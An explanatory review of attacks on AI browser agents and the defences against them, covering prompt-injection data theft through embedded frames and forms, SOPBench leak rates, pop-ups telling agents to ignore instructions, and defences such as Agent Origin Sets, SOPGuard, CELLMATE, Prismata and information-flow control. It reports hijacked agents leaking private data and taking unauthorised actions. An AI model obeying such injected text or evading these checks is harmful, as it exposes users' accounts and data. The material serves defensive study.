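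| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

The first four assistants could both read from one site and write to another, the two abilities an attacker needs to steal data. Copilot could read tabs from different sites without asking, but it couldn't type, so a malicious page couldn't make it fill in a form. Firefox was the most restrictive, giving its assistant only the text of the outer page, and only when the user clicked a button to summarise it.

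Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out a complete data theft against Atlas in Agent Mode. The attacker's page contained a frame from another site and a form that submitted itself. When the user asked for a summary, the agent followed instructions on the page to include the frame's content and enter the summary into the form, which sent the other site's content to the attacker.

The theft also worked in the other direction, with a malicious frame taking content from the page around it. This is more worrying because many pages that show private data may also carry advertisements in frames. Theft from a framed site is more limited, since sites with private data often refuse to load inside a frame or load there without the user's login.

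The evidence about prompt injection is weaker. To test whether agents would follow a page's instructions, the researchers directly asked them to do what the page said. Atlas did, while the models in Claude, Gemini and Comet refused. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include an end-to-end prompt injection. The study therefore shows that nothing outside the model stopped Atlas from moving the data, but not how often a hidden instruction would have made it do so.

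Brave, Google and Microsoft responded thoughtfully to the researchers. According to the paper, Anthropic, Perplexity and Firefox's developers had not replied, although all the companies had more than 60 days' notice. The paper recommends that users avoid these browsers for now. On the project's website, Roesner and Kohlbrenner instead advise caution and warn particularly about Claude for Chrome. Unlike the other assistants, it could run its own JavaScript in any page or frame, so if hijacked, it could do almost anything there that the site's own code could.

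### Why the same-origin policy depends on the model

The same-origin policy stops one site from reading another's content. To get around it in an ordinary browser, an attacker has to find a flaw in code, and persuasive text doesn't help. Browser makers have spent decades removing such flaws. But if an agent can read a bank's page and type on the attacker's page, one successful prompt injection is enough to make it copy content from one to the other. The policy is then only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection, as Roesner and Kohlbrenner argue.

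Even very good resistance to attacks is poor by the standards of browser security. Anthropic gives a 0.08% attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.8, which is one success in 1,250 attempts. If one malicious page in 1,250 could read a visitor's bank account in an ordinary browser, the browser's maker would treat it as an emergency.

Some data also crosses between sites without an injection. Atlas, Gemini and Comet could use earlier chats when answering questions about a new page. Near the end of the tests, Comet correctly listed seven animals that a fictional Alice had said on different pages that she liked, and a page with false information could have added another. Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe a phishing site that gives a wrong phone number for the user's bank, which the agent later repeats as fact. Limiting which sites an agent may use for one task doesn't cover what it remembers from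 earlier tasks.

### Chrome's Agent Origin Sets

Parker describes Google's remedy, Agent Origin Sets, which gives the agent its own version of the boundaries between sites. For each task, Chrome keeps a set of read-only origins, whose content the agent can read, and a set of read-writable origins, where it can also click and type. If an embedded frame comes from an origin in neither set, Chrome leaves it out of what the model receives. The user still sees an advertisement in such a frame, but any instructions in it don't reach the agent.

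The planning model proposes the origins, and a separate gating function decides whether each one is relevant to the user's request. This function never receives page content, so text on a malicious page can't reach it directly. Chrome also checks new origins when a page redirects the browser by itself. The planning model can use pages the user has explicitly shared, but it can't add an origin without the gating function's approval.

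Suppose a user is signed in to 30 sites, and a booking requires reading the mailbox and typing on the airline's site. Without limits, a hijacked agent could take data from any of the 30 sites and type it into any page on the web. With separate limits on which sites it may read and which it may act on, the agent could move data between sites only from the mailbox to the airline. That would help an attacker only if the attacker could read what the airline's site receives.

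Rehberger's attack on Operator, which began with a GitHub issue, shows what a per-task limit could add to a network allowlist. A gating function might well approve the attacker's page, because the issue presented it as a useful tool. But the user's Hacker News settings have nothing to do with a GitHub issue, so a competent gating function should refuse to open them, and the agent would then have no private email address to type. An allowlist that covered all the user's accounts would have let the agent open those settings.

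Reading is hard to separate from acting because few sites let a visitor read much without clicking. The agent may need to dismiss a cookie notice, use a search box or open a message. If a mailbox is read-only, the agent can find a confirmation code there only if the code appears in the inbox preview or at an address the agent can open directly. Many sites that the agent only needs to read would therefore probably have to go into the read-writable set.

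### What Chrome has shipped

Google first released a simpler version that tracked only the read-writable set. Parker explained that it was hard to find the right balance without seeing how users' tasks interacted with the limits. In this version, the agent can type on every site it can read. If the flat search also involves the user's mailbox, a fraudulent letting agency could put instructions on its page for the agent to copy messages into the enquiry form, and the origin check would allow this because both sites belong to the task.

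Google's later descriptions don't show that Chrome has added the second, read-only set of origins. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) states that Chrome limits an agent to origins relevant to the immediate task, but doesn't mention a separate read-only set. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* tells users that Gemini chooses which sites to use, can reach sites where they are signed in, and restricts its activity to relevant sites. It adds that the safeguards don't guarantee protection against all risks.

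The public source code of Chromium (2025), the open-source project behind Chrome, gives a partial view of these limits. The general mechanism for checking an agent's moves between origins is on by default, as are a blocklist and a prompt before the agent opens a sensitive site. But the setting that requires confirmation for each new origin is off by default. According to comments in the code, this confirmation can come from a Google server or the user, and a trial mode can ask the server and only log its answer. By default, the agent's tool requests can also add new origins implicitly. The code can hide frames from other sites in screenshots, but only through a screenshot method that is off by default.

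Google can change these settings remotely, so the defaults don't show what any particular user's browser does. They do show that the code may contain the full design without it being active. Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests give another reason for doubt, because Gemini read frames from other origins less than two months after Parker's description appeared. However, a question about a page may not go through the same checks as a multi-step task, and Google may have changed the product since.

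### Checking where data came from with SOPGuard

Agent Origin Sets restrict which sites the agent can use. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead presents SOPGuard, which lets the agent visit any site and checks the text the agent is about to type. SOPGuard asks the user before the agent writes data from one origin into a page from another.

The researchers first built SOPBench, a benchmark that measures how often agents move private data between sites. It has ten kinds of page with private data, such as banking, email and pharmacy pages, and five kinds where a leak could occur: X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. Most of the pages are synthetic, so the tests expose no real user's data.

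Wang and colleagues call it a proactive violation when an attacker causes the transfer. The user asks the agent to do something with private data on one page, such as checking an order. The user then gives it an ordinary task on a second page, such as replying to a post, where the attacker has hidden instructions. The private data is still in the agent's history, so the agent can leak it without returning to the first page. The researchers counted a violation only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker had requested.

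ChatGPT Atlas, running GPT-5.5, leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs, and Comet, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, leaked it in 92 of 150. The researchers tested BrowserOS, an open-source browser with a built-in agent, more extensively because they could automate the tests. With GPT-5.4, it leaked data to Google Forms in 98% of runs on average, but to Reddit in only 20%. The attacker controls the whole Google Form, and the user has asked the agent to fill it in, so a request for more data fits the task. On Reddit, the attacker controls only a post or comment. When the researchers used software to refine the attacks by trial and error, the rate for Reddit rose to 54%.

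These rates are far above those Anthropic reports for its latest models. They probably overstate the risk from current agents, because the models in SOPBench are older and the tests put the attacker's text where the agent will read it just after handling private data. But that sequence is realistic, since it occurs when someone asks an agent to check a bank balance and then fill in a survey.

A passive violation happens without an attacker. The researchers embedded a page with private data in a page from another site and asked the agent to summarise the whole outer page in a text box on that page. BrowserOS copied the private data into the outer page in every run, with all three models tested. This was almost inevitable because the task covered everything on the page. The researchers saw no violations when the agent visited the two pages separately and neither contained an attack. Accidental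 leaks therefore seem to depend on embedded frames, which many sensitive sites restrict.

SOPGuard works in four steps:

1. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the content in a database with a label for the page's origin.
2. When the agent produces something new, such as a summary or an average, SOPGuard asks the agent's model which stored items it used. The new text receives the labels of all those items.
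3. Before the agent types into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with the page's origin.
4. If any label differs, SOPGuard shows the user both origins and waits for approval.

Suppose the agent reads a salary on an employer's payroll site, works out the monthly figure and is about to enter it on a letting agency's form. The monthly figure doesn't appear on the payroll site, but it inherits that site's label, so SOPGuard prompts the user for approval. The maximum rent in the user's request has no label, so the agent can type it into any agency's search box without approval.

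SOPGuard reduced the violation rate in BrowserOS to zero. It increased running time by 2% to 6% and made no statistically detectable difference to how well the agent completed its tasks. Wang and colleagues don't count a transfer that the user approves as a violation, so the zero rate is little evidence of how users would respond to the prompts. A user who approves every transfer would leak as much data with SOPGuard as without it.

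### Site permissions in Claude in Chrome

Anthropic relies more on users and administrators to choose the sites. The *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes two versions of the extension's side panel. In the classic version, when the user chooses manual approval, Claude first proposes a plan that lists the websites it will use. Once the user approves the plan, Claude can work on those sites but has to ask before using any others. The approved list resembles an allowlist for a single task. Claude writes the plan from the user's request, so a malicious page that Claude opens later can't add a site without the user's approval.

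The newer panel, which runs as a session of Anthropic's Cowork agent, has no such plan. With manual approval, Claude asks before each action, and the user can allow it once, allow everything on that website, or refuse. But the default is automatic approval, in which Claude checks its own actions for safety and asks the user only when needed. Most users will therefore probably never choose a list of sites for a task.

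A permission for a whole site covers both reading and acting. Someone who always allows Claude on a webmail site so that it can find confirmation codes also allows it to click "Reply". Claude still has to ask before downloading a file, entering potentially sensitive information or granting an authorisation, but these exceptions depend on the kind of action, not on whether the task requires Claude to act on that site.

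Anthropic also blocks Claude from opening certain categories of site. In the August 2025 pilot, these were financial services, adult content and pirated content (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Anthropic's current safety guide lists only adult and pirated content, and Claude asks permission before it opens a financial site. This change makes the extension more useful to someone who wants to download a bank statement, but protection on financial sites now depends on the user's decision instead of a fixed block. Anthropic acknowledges that its lists probably miss some sites.

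Administrators can set firmer limits. Anthropic lets them list the sites Claude may use and those it may never use, and recommends starting with a restrictive list. According to Anthropic, the same lists apply to the browser built into Cowork. For organisations that have turned on settings for HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health data, the extension is off by default. If an owner turns it on, it can't open any site until the owner allows specific sites or changes the default. Chrome offers similar controls, and Google's *Gemini in Chrome* names policies that allow or block particular addresses for Chrome's agent.

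Unlike the same list in a firewall, an administrator's list in the browser still lets employees visit other sites themselves. But it works no better for tasks on the open web, where nobody can list the sites in advance.

### When a model decides which sites are relevant

A limit that adapts to each task needs someone or something to decide what the task requires. A user can do this for a booking on two sites, but approving each site in a search across 40 agencies would take much of the time the agent was meant to save. Google therefore gives most of these decisions to a model.

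Roesner and Kohlbrenner object that Google hasn't made clear how it determines relevance, or how well the method resists malicious input. Keeping page content away from the gating function prevents the most direct attack, but an attacker may still influence its decisions through the planning model, which proposes the origins and may already have read the attacker's page. The attacker also chooses the domain name, and an address that contains the town's name and the word "lettings" will look relevant to a search for a flat whether or not the agency is honest.

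The same isolation leaves the gating function with less evidence. It never receives the page, so it can't detect warning signs that a person might notice, such as an agency's site that has no street address and asks for a passport before a viewing. It is therefore better at keeping the agent out of unrelated sites than at choosing among plausible ones. During a flat search, it should be able to rule out the user's pharmacy account, but it has little basis for deciding which of two unknown agencies should get the user's phone number.

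A gating function that refuses legitimate sites makes the agent less useful. If it wrongly refused 2% of them, and its mistakes were independent, a search across 40 legitimate sites would meet at least one wrong refusal 55% of the time (1 − 0.98^40). The developer could make the function more permissive, but it would then also approve more of an attacker's sites.

SOPGuard's use of a model is riskier in one respect, because the model that identifies where a piece of text came from is the agent's own, which has read the attacker's page. If the model wrongly attributes the text to the page where the agent is about to type, SOPGuard finds no mismatch and doesn't prompt the user. Wang and colleagues tried to cause this mistake with injected text. Hand-written attacks had almost no effect, and automatically refined ones raised the violation rate only slightly, after many more attempts. The attack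 is difficult because the injected text has to make the agent both leak the data and misidentify the data's source. If the agent copies stored text unchanged, SOPGuard can look up the label without using the model.

A simpler rule would give every new piece of text the labels of all the sites visited so far. This requires no judgement, so an attacker couldn't persuade a model not to apply it. But after a visit to the payroll site, the agent would need approval to type almost anything on any other site, even text unrelated to the salary. Wang and colleagues found that this rule assigned the wrong labels much more often than the model did. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 matched human annotators closely, scoring at least 0.955 out of 1 with data from up to ten origins. The smaller, cheaper GPT-5.4-mini was less accurate.

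### Legitimate tasks that move data between sites

The same-origin policy works for web pages partly because most pages don't need to read other sites' content. Agents often do, as in Parker's example of an agent that collects ingredients from one site and fills a shopping cart on another. The expense claim also requires the agent to read one site and act on another.

Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested SOPGuard on such a task in *SPIDES*, using imitation websites they built to evaluate their own system for tracking information. The agent had to check a speaker's advertised discount on a deals site against its regular price on a shopping search engine, so it had to carry the product's name from one site to the other. The name was harmless, but SOPGuard asked for approval in all 25 runs, 33 times in total.

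Zverev and colleagues were promoting an alternative to SOPGuard, and this case suits their argument. Their wider results are more favorable to SOPGuard. Although 22 of their 56 ordinary tasks required moving data between sites, SOPGuard requested approval an average of only 0.22 times per completed task, or about once every five tasks, which seems acceptable. The larger problem is that the prompt for a speaker's name looks much like the prompt for a salary, because SOPGuard's labels record where data came from but not how private it is.

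Agent Origin Sets would handle the speaker task without a prompt if the gating function approved both sites. But this approval covers any data the agent can read on the two sites, not just the product's name. If the user had an account with the search engine, a malicious page on the deals site could also contain instructions to send it the user's search history. Site-level limits suit tasks in which none of the permitted sites holds much that the others shouldn't receive. They don't suit the expense claim, because the mailbox contains far more than receipts.

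### Harm within a single site

A rule about transfers between sites can't prevent harm that stays on one site. Zverev and colleagues demonstrated this on an imitation social network, where a malicious direct message contained instructions for the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into the user's public profile. The address and the profile had the same origin, so SOPGuard did not require approval, and the agent published the address in all 25 runs.

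The researchers obtained this figure by assuming the worst case, in which any attacker's instruction that reaches the model succeeds. Their test software carried out the attacker's actions in the model's place, so the figure does not mean that real models would obey such a message every time. The 25 runs show that SOPGuard had no rule to stop the disclosure once the attacker controlled the agent. Under the same assumption, between 53% and 73% of all attacks in the benchmark succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model. Half of those attacks aimed to make the agent take an unauthorised action, which SOPGuard was not designed to prevent, rather than leak data.

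Real sites also mix private and public areas. On GitHub, a private repository and a public issue can share an origin. Google Docs and Google Forms share one too, so SOPGuard would let an agent copy text from a user's private document into a stranger's form without asking. An origin identifies whose server delivers a page, but not who wrote the page or who will read what the agent types there.

Read-only access could have stopped the theft of the recovery address. If the user had asked only for a summary of recent messages, a browser applying both of Chrome's planned sets could have let the agent read the social network without editing the profile. But a user who asks the agent to answer the messages has to let it type and click on the site. The limit then allows both the click that sends a reply and the click that saves the changed profile.

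## Working out what a click will do before allowing it

To let an agent reply to messages but not edit the user's profile, the software around it (the harness) has to determine which of the two a click will do. The harness receives an action such as "click at 246, 1023", which may open a link, buy a sofa or delete an account, depending on what is on the screen. Security researchers call this distance between a low-level action and its real effect the semantic gap.

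Named tools largely avoid the problem. If an agent calls a "send email" tool with a recipient, a subject and a message, a program can check the recipient against a list of approved addresses before the email is sent. Conventional computer systems also have layers where a rule makes sense. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) gives the example of an operating system that controls which files a browser can write to, while the browser controls which cookies go to which site. An agent that uses buttons, command lines and programming interfaces has no single layer at which to enforce a rule about purchases.

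Rules about which actions an agent may take are easy to get around, as Meng and colleagues found when their agent reached Hacker News through a search engine. A developer could block search engines too, but the agent could still follow a link from another page, and nobody can list every sequence of clicks that leads to a given page. Two research systems use other evidence to work out what a click will do. CELLMATE checks the network request that the click produces, and Prismata examines where the button sits on the page.

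### Checking the request with CELLMATE

Clicking a button on a website usually doesn't change the user's account until the browser sends a request to the site's server. On GitLab, for example, the request that adds an SSH key is the same whichever button the agent clicked. Meng and colleagues therefore built CELLMATE as a Chrome extension that intercepts requests.

CELLMATE needs an agent sitemap, which lists a site's security-relevant requests and explains what each one does. It also needs a set of ready-made policies that allow those actions, deny them or allow them under a condition. Suppose a user asks an agent to view their Amazon cart and check out if the total is no more than $50:

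1. A model reads the user's request, but no web pages, and predicts that the task needs amazon.com.
2. The model chooses the smallest set of Amazon policies that covers the task. One allows viewing the cart, and the other allows an order up to a maximum amount, which the model sets to $50.
3. CELLMATE shows the user these policies and the amount. Once the user confirms them, only the user can change them.
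4. The agent opens the cart. The request matches the sitemap's "ViewCart" entry, so CELLMATE allows it.
5. The agent clicks the button to place the order. The request matches "PlaceOrder", so CELLMATE compares the total with $50 and blocks the request if the total is higher.

The total appears on the checkout page but not in the order request, so the sitemap also has to specify where to find it. CELLMATE stores the latest total because the page closes before the request goes out. If the agent increased a quantity and ordered before the page updated, CELLMATE would check an old total. To prevent this, it slows the agent down so that each change takes effect. Two separate orders of $49 would each satisfy the limit, but a policy can count orders and allow only one.

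To test the blocking, Meng and colleagues used WASP, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks on web agents. WASP's attacks rarely succeeded against the models the team tried, so the team assumed the attacker already controlled the agent. They wrote 12 scripts that directly pursued WASP's attack goals on GitLab, such as deleting a project or adding the attacker's SSH key, while the user's task was only to comment on an issue or upvote it. CELLMATE blocked all 12. Each script attempted something the policy forbade, so the result shows that CELLMATE enforces a correct policy but doesn't show that the policy will always be correct.

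Models usually chose the right policies. On 209 tasks involving shopping, travel and code-hosting sites, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each chose exactly the right set in over 94% of tasks in every category. They were less reliable when they also had to fill in values such as a price limit. On 32 such shopping tasks, Gemini got everything right in 26 and Claude in 31. Newer models probably do better. A missing permission makes the task fail, and an unnecessary one gives a hijacked agent more power. CELLMATE relies on the user to notice either mistake before confirming.

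CELLMATE's checks add little delay compared with the several seconds an agent's model may take to choose each action. A series of 11 page visits took 13.93 seconds without CELLMATE, 14.94 seconds with a sitemap of 100 entries (7.25% longer) and 16.02 seconds with 300 entries (15% longer).

### Checking the page with Prismata

CELLMATE can't distinguish between actions on a site until someone has written a sitemap for it. Prismata (Villa and Tan, 2026) needs no help from the site. It works out which parts of a page the task requires, then removes or disables the rest before the agent receives the page.

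A model has to read the page to work out what its buttons do, but an attacker may have written some of the text. Prismata limits this exposure by using the way page elements nest. A "Reset password" button, for example, might sit inside a settings menu, which sits inside the page header. The button's "critical path" is Prismata's term for this chain of elements from the top of the page down to the button. Prismata gives a model the user's task and one critical path, and the model judges whether the task needs that button. If a product review elsewhere on the page contains instructions to reset the password, the model does not receive them when it makes this decision.

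The "Reply" button under the review is harder to judge, because its path may include the attacker's text. Prismata therefore also works down each path one level at a time, fixing a trust label for each level before revealing the next. A heading or a name in the page's code, such as "Customer reviews", usually comes before the reviews. When Prismata reaches that heading or name, it labels everything inside the section as user content, and nothing further down can regain a higher trust level. If the task doesn't need the reviews, Prismata removes them. Otherwise, the agent can read them but can't click or type there. This procedure adapts the Biba integrity model, a 1977 set of rules that keeps less trusted data from affecting more trusted data.

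Ordinary code then enforces the labels. If an attacker persuades the agent to click a disabled button, the code rejects the click.

Villa and Tan surveyed saved pages from more than 1,500 popular sites to measure how often an attacker's text could reach these decisions. They found 90,408 pieces of content from users, sellers or other outside parties. Only 1,086 of them, or 1.2%, lay on the path to something an agent could click or fill in. In all but 94, a heading or similar cue came first. Most of the 94 led only to ordinary links, which shouldn't change anything in the user's account if the site is well built. The remaining 15 led to buttons and other controls.

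The 1.2% is a share of content rather than pages. The survey covered 5,664 pages, so there was about one such path for every five pages, and about one path without a warning cue for every 60 pages. An attacker can also look for sites where the cues are missing. Language models labelled the content using instructions that the researchers had refined on manually checked pages, so the counts omit any untrusted content that the models mislabelled as the site's own.

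In the main experiment, an agent running GPT-5.4-mini encountered pop-ups designed to lure it away from its WebArena tasks. An attack succeeded if the agent interacted with the malicious content.

| Pop-up | Attack success without Prismata | Attack success with Prismata | Tasks completed without Prismata | Tasks completed with Prismata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | n/a | 29.9% | 26.6% |
| Offers a shortcut | 63.9% | 2.1% | 11.2% | 24.4% |
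| Claims the task is complete | 92.5% | 0% | 2.3% | 24.8% |
| Tells the agent to ignore its instructions | 100% | 0% | 0% | 19.9% |

Prismata cut the average success rate of pop-up attacks from 85.5% to 0.7%. Pop-ups are a favourable test because most tasks don't need them and Prismata can remove them entirely. When there was no attack, Prismata lowered the agent's task completion rate by 3.3 percentage points, so the agent completed about one-ninth fewer tasks. This agent failed most tasks even without Prismata, so the effect on a more capable agent is uncertain. Prismata also raised the cost of model requests for a set of 20 tasks from $1.11 to $1.62, even though it reused earlier labels where it could.

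Iqbal objects that Prismata still relies on a model's judgement to infer who wrote each element from cues in the page's code. Third-party scripts can write content directly into a site's own page, and that content may carry no such cue. Iqbal's alternative, INTACT, records which script created or changed each element. On 1,270 real pages, the browser's standard method attributed 58.7% of third-party elements to the site itself.

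INTACT also shows the model one element at a time, with a log of the steps planned so far but no text from other elements. The harness allows only actions that the element's type supports, so it rejects a click on a plain heading regardless of the heading's text. It also asks the user before acting on third-party elements. In tests on 1,091 pages, 12.8% of attacks got past INTACT's planner, compared with 73.1% for a conventional planner. The attacks that got past INTACT's planner could only trigger a request for the user's consent. Isolating the elements disrupted 3.7% of tasks.

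However, INTACT treats everything the site's own server delivers as trusted, so a malicious review stored by a shop counts as the shop's content. The isolation still keeps the review's text out of decisions about other buttons. Prismata is better suited to identifying the review as written by an outsider, but it filters only text, so it doesn't stop instructions hidden in images.

*AC4A* (2026) restricts what an agent sees by covering forbidden parts of a page with dark boxes before the agent receives the page. In a demonstration on a game's website, an agent with read permission could view past games, but boxes covered the delete buttons. Someone first has to write a configuration file that links the page's elements to permissions, so AC4A, like CELLMATE, needs preparation for each site.

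### Tools that websites declare

Websites could also close the semantic gap by giving agents named tools. WebMCP, a proposed web standard, lets a page declare tools such as "checkout" or "filter_results" and the inputs each one accepts. An agent can then call "checkout" instead of working out which button to click. Chrome for Developers (2026) invites sites to try WebMCP in a public trial that started with Chrome 149.

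Sites can also attach hints to their tools. According to Chrome for Developers, one hint marks tools that change nothing, another marks tools that take serious or irreversible actions such as transferring money, and a third marks tools whose output may contain material from users or other outside sources. A browser can use these hints to decide when to ask the user for confirmation.

The names and hints are only as reliable as the site that supplies them. Jones (2025), writing to a W3C security mailing list, quotes the WebMCP security document's warning that a tool's declared intent may not match its behaviour. Even an honest site can choose an ambiguous name. W3C's *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* gives the example of a tool called "finalizeCart", which might complete the purchase when the user only wanted to view the final cart.

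In June 2026, Chrome for Developers warned that a malicious site could hide instructions in a tool's name, description or parameters, and that a trustworthy site's tool could return an attacker's text, for example in a user comment. It advises developers to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or hint clearly states otherwise. This is a sensible default when a site omits the hint, but it does little against a site that falsely marks a tool as read-only.

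An attacker can also gain control of an honest site's tools, because third-party scripts on a page can use the same tool list as the site's own code. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a compromised script could replace a legitimate tool or misdescribe a malicious one. The same researchers later built *WebMCP-Phalanx* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which compares a tool's declared behavior with its actual behavior. If a supposedly read-only tool sends data out, the browser marks it as untrusted. The comparison happens while the tool runs, so it may be too late to stop the first leak.

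WebMCP's security rules may still change. W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026) records that in August the architecture, privacy and security reviews were unfinished and the threat model was still a draft.

A list of declared tools also doesn't limit an agent that can still click. *Intent to Experiment* expects sites to declare tools for tasks they value. Few will have a reason to offer a tool for deleting an account, but the delete button remains on the page. An agent sitemap, by contrast, has to list every security-relevant action, including those no agent should take.

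### Sites without a map

CELLMATE gives the agent no permissions unless the user's request names the sites. Even "purchase a coffee maker" is too vague, because it doesn't specify a shop. The flat search, which runs across whatever letting sites cover the area, would therefore stop before the first click.

Even if the user named the agencies, most would probably have no sitemap. Meng and colleagues expect web developers to write the maps, and compare the work to documenting a programming interface. They wrote their GitLab map of 51 operations by hand. They also suggest that outside volunteers could maintain maps, as they do for ad-blocking lists. That may work for Amazon, but volunteers are unlikely to maintain a map for a letting agency with three employees. Iqbal notes that sites have been slow to adopt even well-established security measures.

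Software could write the maps instead. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) presents COBRA, which builds on CELLMATE's method of intercepting requests. An accompanying tool can crawl a site and draft a map for the user to approve, and COBRA asks for approval again if the map changes. Without a map, COBRA limits only which sites the agent can contact. Approving a draft for each of 40 agencies would take the user at least as long as approving the sites, and few users could tell whether a draft was correct.

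A map can't make a dishonest site safe, because a fraudulent agency could write one that describes a passport upload as "view listing". Maps are more useful for protecting the user's accounts on honest sites, but they have to be complete. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) tested a check on a server address that grants access to a user's account. Text on a web page couldn't change what the check allowed, but it could steer the agent to an unchecked address with the same effect.

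Prismata doesn't require a map, so it can work on an unfamiliar agency's site. It might disable an advertisement while leaving the search box and enquiry form available. But it assumes that the site is honest and that the danger comes from content other people put on it. If the agency is fraudulent, the form that collects the user's passport looks like part of the task.

### Requests that software can't interpret

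Checking requests works only if the software can interpret them. Many sites use WebSockets, connections that stay open so that the browser and server can exchange messages in real time. The messages often describe small changes in a format that only the site uses. In a shared document, for example, one message might add a comma and another might delete a paragraph, and the software may be unable to tell them apart. Meng and colleagues leave this problem to future work. An administrator could block the connection, but that would disable the site's live features.

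Prismata avoids this problem because it checks the button before the click, whatever format the site uses to send the result. But it can't detect a misleading button. If a button labelled "Show details" places an order, Prismata may leave it enabled, whereas CELLMATE could recognise the order request. Using both would cover more cases if the site has a map and sends requests that CELLMATE can read.

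### Harm within the task

Both systems try to give the agent only the permissions its task requires, so neither can prevent all misuse of those permissions. If the user asks for a coffee maker on Amazon for up to $200, CELLMATE has to let the agent add items to the cart and place an order, so a hijacked agent could spend the $200 on something else. Prismata doesn't address fake reviews that persuade an agent to choose a worse product, because the agent needs to read reviews to compare products.

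Stricter rules help when someone knows the right value in advance. COBRA can require a particular value in a request, such as the account number for a bank transfer. If neither the user nor a source the user authorised can supply an important value, COBRA prompts the user for it before starting. Zingrillo and colleagues' tests included attacks that changed a value but not the site or the type of action. None of the 199 attack runs succeeded against the complete system, but 174 succeeded when the researchers turned off the protection each test targeted.

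Such a rule has to include every detail that matters. *The Agent Clicks Approve* points out that a rule for granting access also permits access to the wrong account if it names only the program that will receive access.

For the expense claim, COBRA could set the reimbursement account in advance, because the employee already knows it. The amounts are harder because they come from the receipts. If the employee accepts receipts as a source, a malicious one can inflate the claim, but if the employee types in the amounts, the agent saves much less work. When the agent writes a message, there is no correct text to compare it with, and checking it for private data would require labels that follow the data from its source.

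### Desktop programs

Desktop programs often produce no web request that CELLMATE or COBRA could check, such as when an agent deletes a folder, changes a formula or clicks "Send" in a mail program. The operating system can stop the agent from writing to certain files, but it may be impossible to tell from the mail program's encrypted connection whether the program is fetching messages or sending a contract. If the agent works from screenshots, Prismata also has no page code in which to trace a button's path.

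Developers can instead use a second model to predict what an action will do. In *WebGuard* (2025), this model interprets the web page, predicts the outcome of the proposed action and rates the action as safe, low risk or high risk. On the desktop, *OSGuard* (2026) gives a model the user's instruction, the current state of the screen and the proposed action. The model allows the action or blocks it as unrelated or unsafe. If it blocks the action, it explains why, and the agent can revise its proposal up to twice.

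Other systems make the prediction more explicit. *SafePred* (2026) first asks a model what will change immediately, such as whether the action will save a file or open an external link, and then what the long-term consequences might be. *SeerGuard* (2026), which works on mobile devices, describes the expected result of an action in words instead of generating an image of the next screen, because the description takes less computation and contains what matters for safety.

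A click's effect is easy to predict when a dialog reads "Permanently delete 214 files?" and the agent is about to click "Yes". An unlabelled icon gives the model less information, and the same keyboard shortcut may send a message in one program and start a new line in another. An attacker can also draw a fake dialog on a web page, with a button labelled "Cancel" that does something else. The model that checks the action uses the same screen as the agent, so the attacker's text can mislead both. CELLMATE's policy selector avoids this by never reading web pages.

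The screen can also change between the prediction and the click, as the Forbes home page did when an advertisement loaded late. Taking another screenshot just before the click leaves less time for such a change but doesn't rule it out.

Developers can rely less on predictions by moving the riskiest steps out of desktop programs. For the expense claim, the agent could fetch receipts with a tool that reads mail but can't send it, and file the claim through the expense system's website, where software can check the requests. It would then need the desktop only for the spreadsheet, and it could work on a copy that the employee could discard if the agent damaged it.

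## Tracking which data influenced an action

Software that can determine exactly what a click will do can still allow the wrong payment. Suppose a tenant asks an agent to pay this month's rent of €900 through a bank's website. The tenant might type the landlord's account number into the request, or the agent might take it from an email claiming that the landlord has changed banks. A policy that permits one payment of up to €900 allows both payments because it doesn't check whether the account number came from the tenant or the email.

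Zverev and colleagues criticize CELLMATE for checking whether a policy permits a request but not whether untrusted content influenced it. COBRA can fix a value such as an account number in advance if the tenant supplies it, but agents often have to look such values up. Information-flow control addresses this gap by labelling data with its trust level and permitted readers, then checking the labels before an action runs.

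### Labels for trust and for readers

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea, which dates from the 1970s, to AI agents. Each piece of data carries two labels. The integrity label is "untrusted" if an attacker could have written or altered the data, and "trusted" otherwise. The reader label lists who may receive the data. For example, a stranger's public comment is untrusted and anyone may read it. A bank balance is trusted, and only the user and the bank may read it.

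When software combines two pieces of data, the result's label carries the restrictions of both. The result is untrusted if either piece was untrusted, and only those allowed to read both pieces may read it. For example, if the user, their employer and their letting agency may read a payslip, and the user, their bank and the letting agency may read a bank statement, then only the user and the letting agency may read a summary of both.

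The software then applies two rules before the agent acts. A consequential action, such as a payment, may go ahead only if no untrusted data influenced it. Data may go only to recipients on its reader list. The first rule allows the rent payment to the number the tenant typed but blocks the payment to the number from the email.

Labels are harder to apply to a language model than to ordinary code, because anything the model has read may affect what it writes. Costa and colleagues therefore give each output the combined label of everything in the model's context. After the agent reads one stranger's email, the whole conversation is untrusted, and every later payment or booking breaks the rule. This is safe, but it makes the assistant much less useful once it has opened the mailbox.

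The labels also don't stop an agent from revealing private information through the pages it chooses to open. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because preventing it would essentially bar the agent from taking any publicly visible action after reading something private.

### One model plans and another reads

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a way to keep the conversation trusted by dividing the work between two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never sees text from outsiders. The quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between them. To summarise an email, they work as follows:

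1. The privileged model requests the latest email. The controller fetches it, stores it as $VAR1 and tells the model only that name.
2. The privileged model requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller sends the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as $VAR2.
3. The privileged model tells the controller to show the user $VAR2, which it has never read.

A malicious email can distort the summary, but it can't make the privileged model delete the mailbox. Willison still called the solution "pretty bad", because it makes the software more complex and the assistant worse to use.

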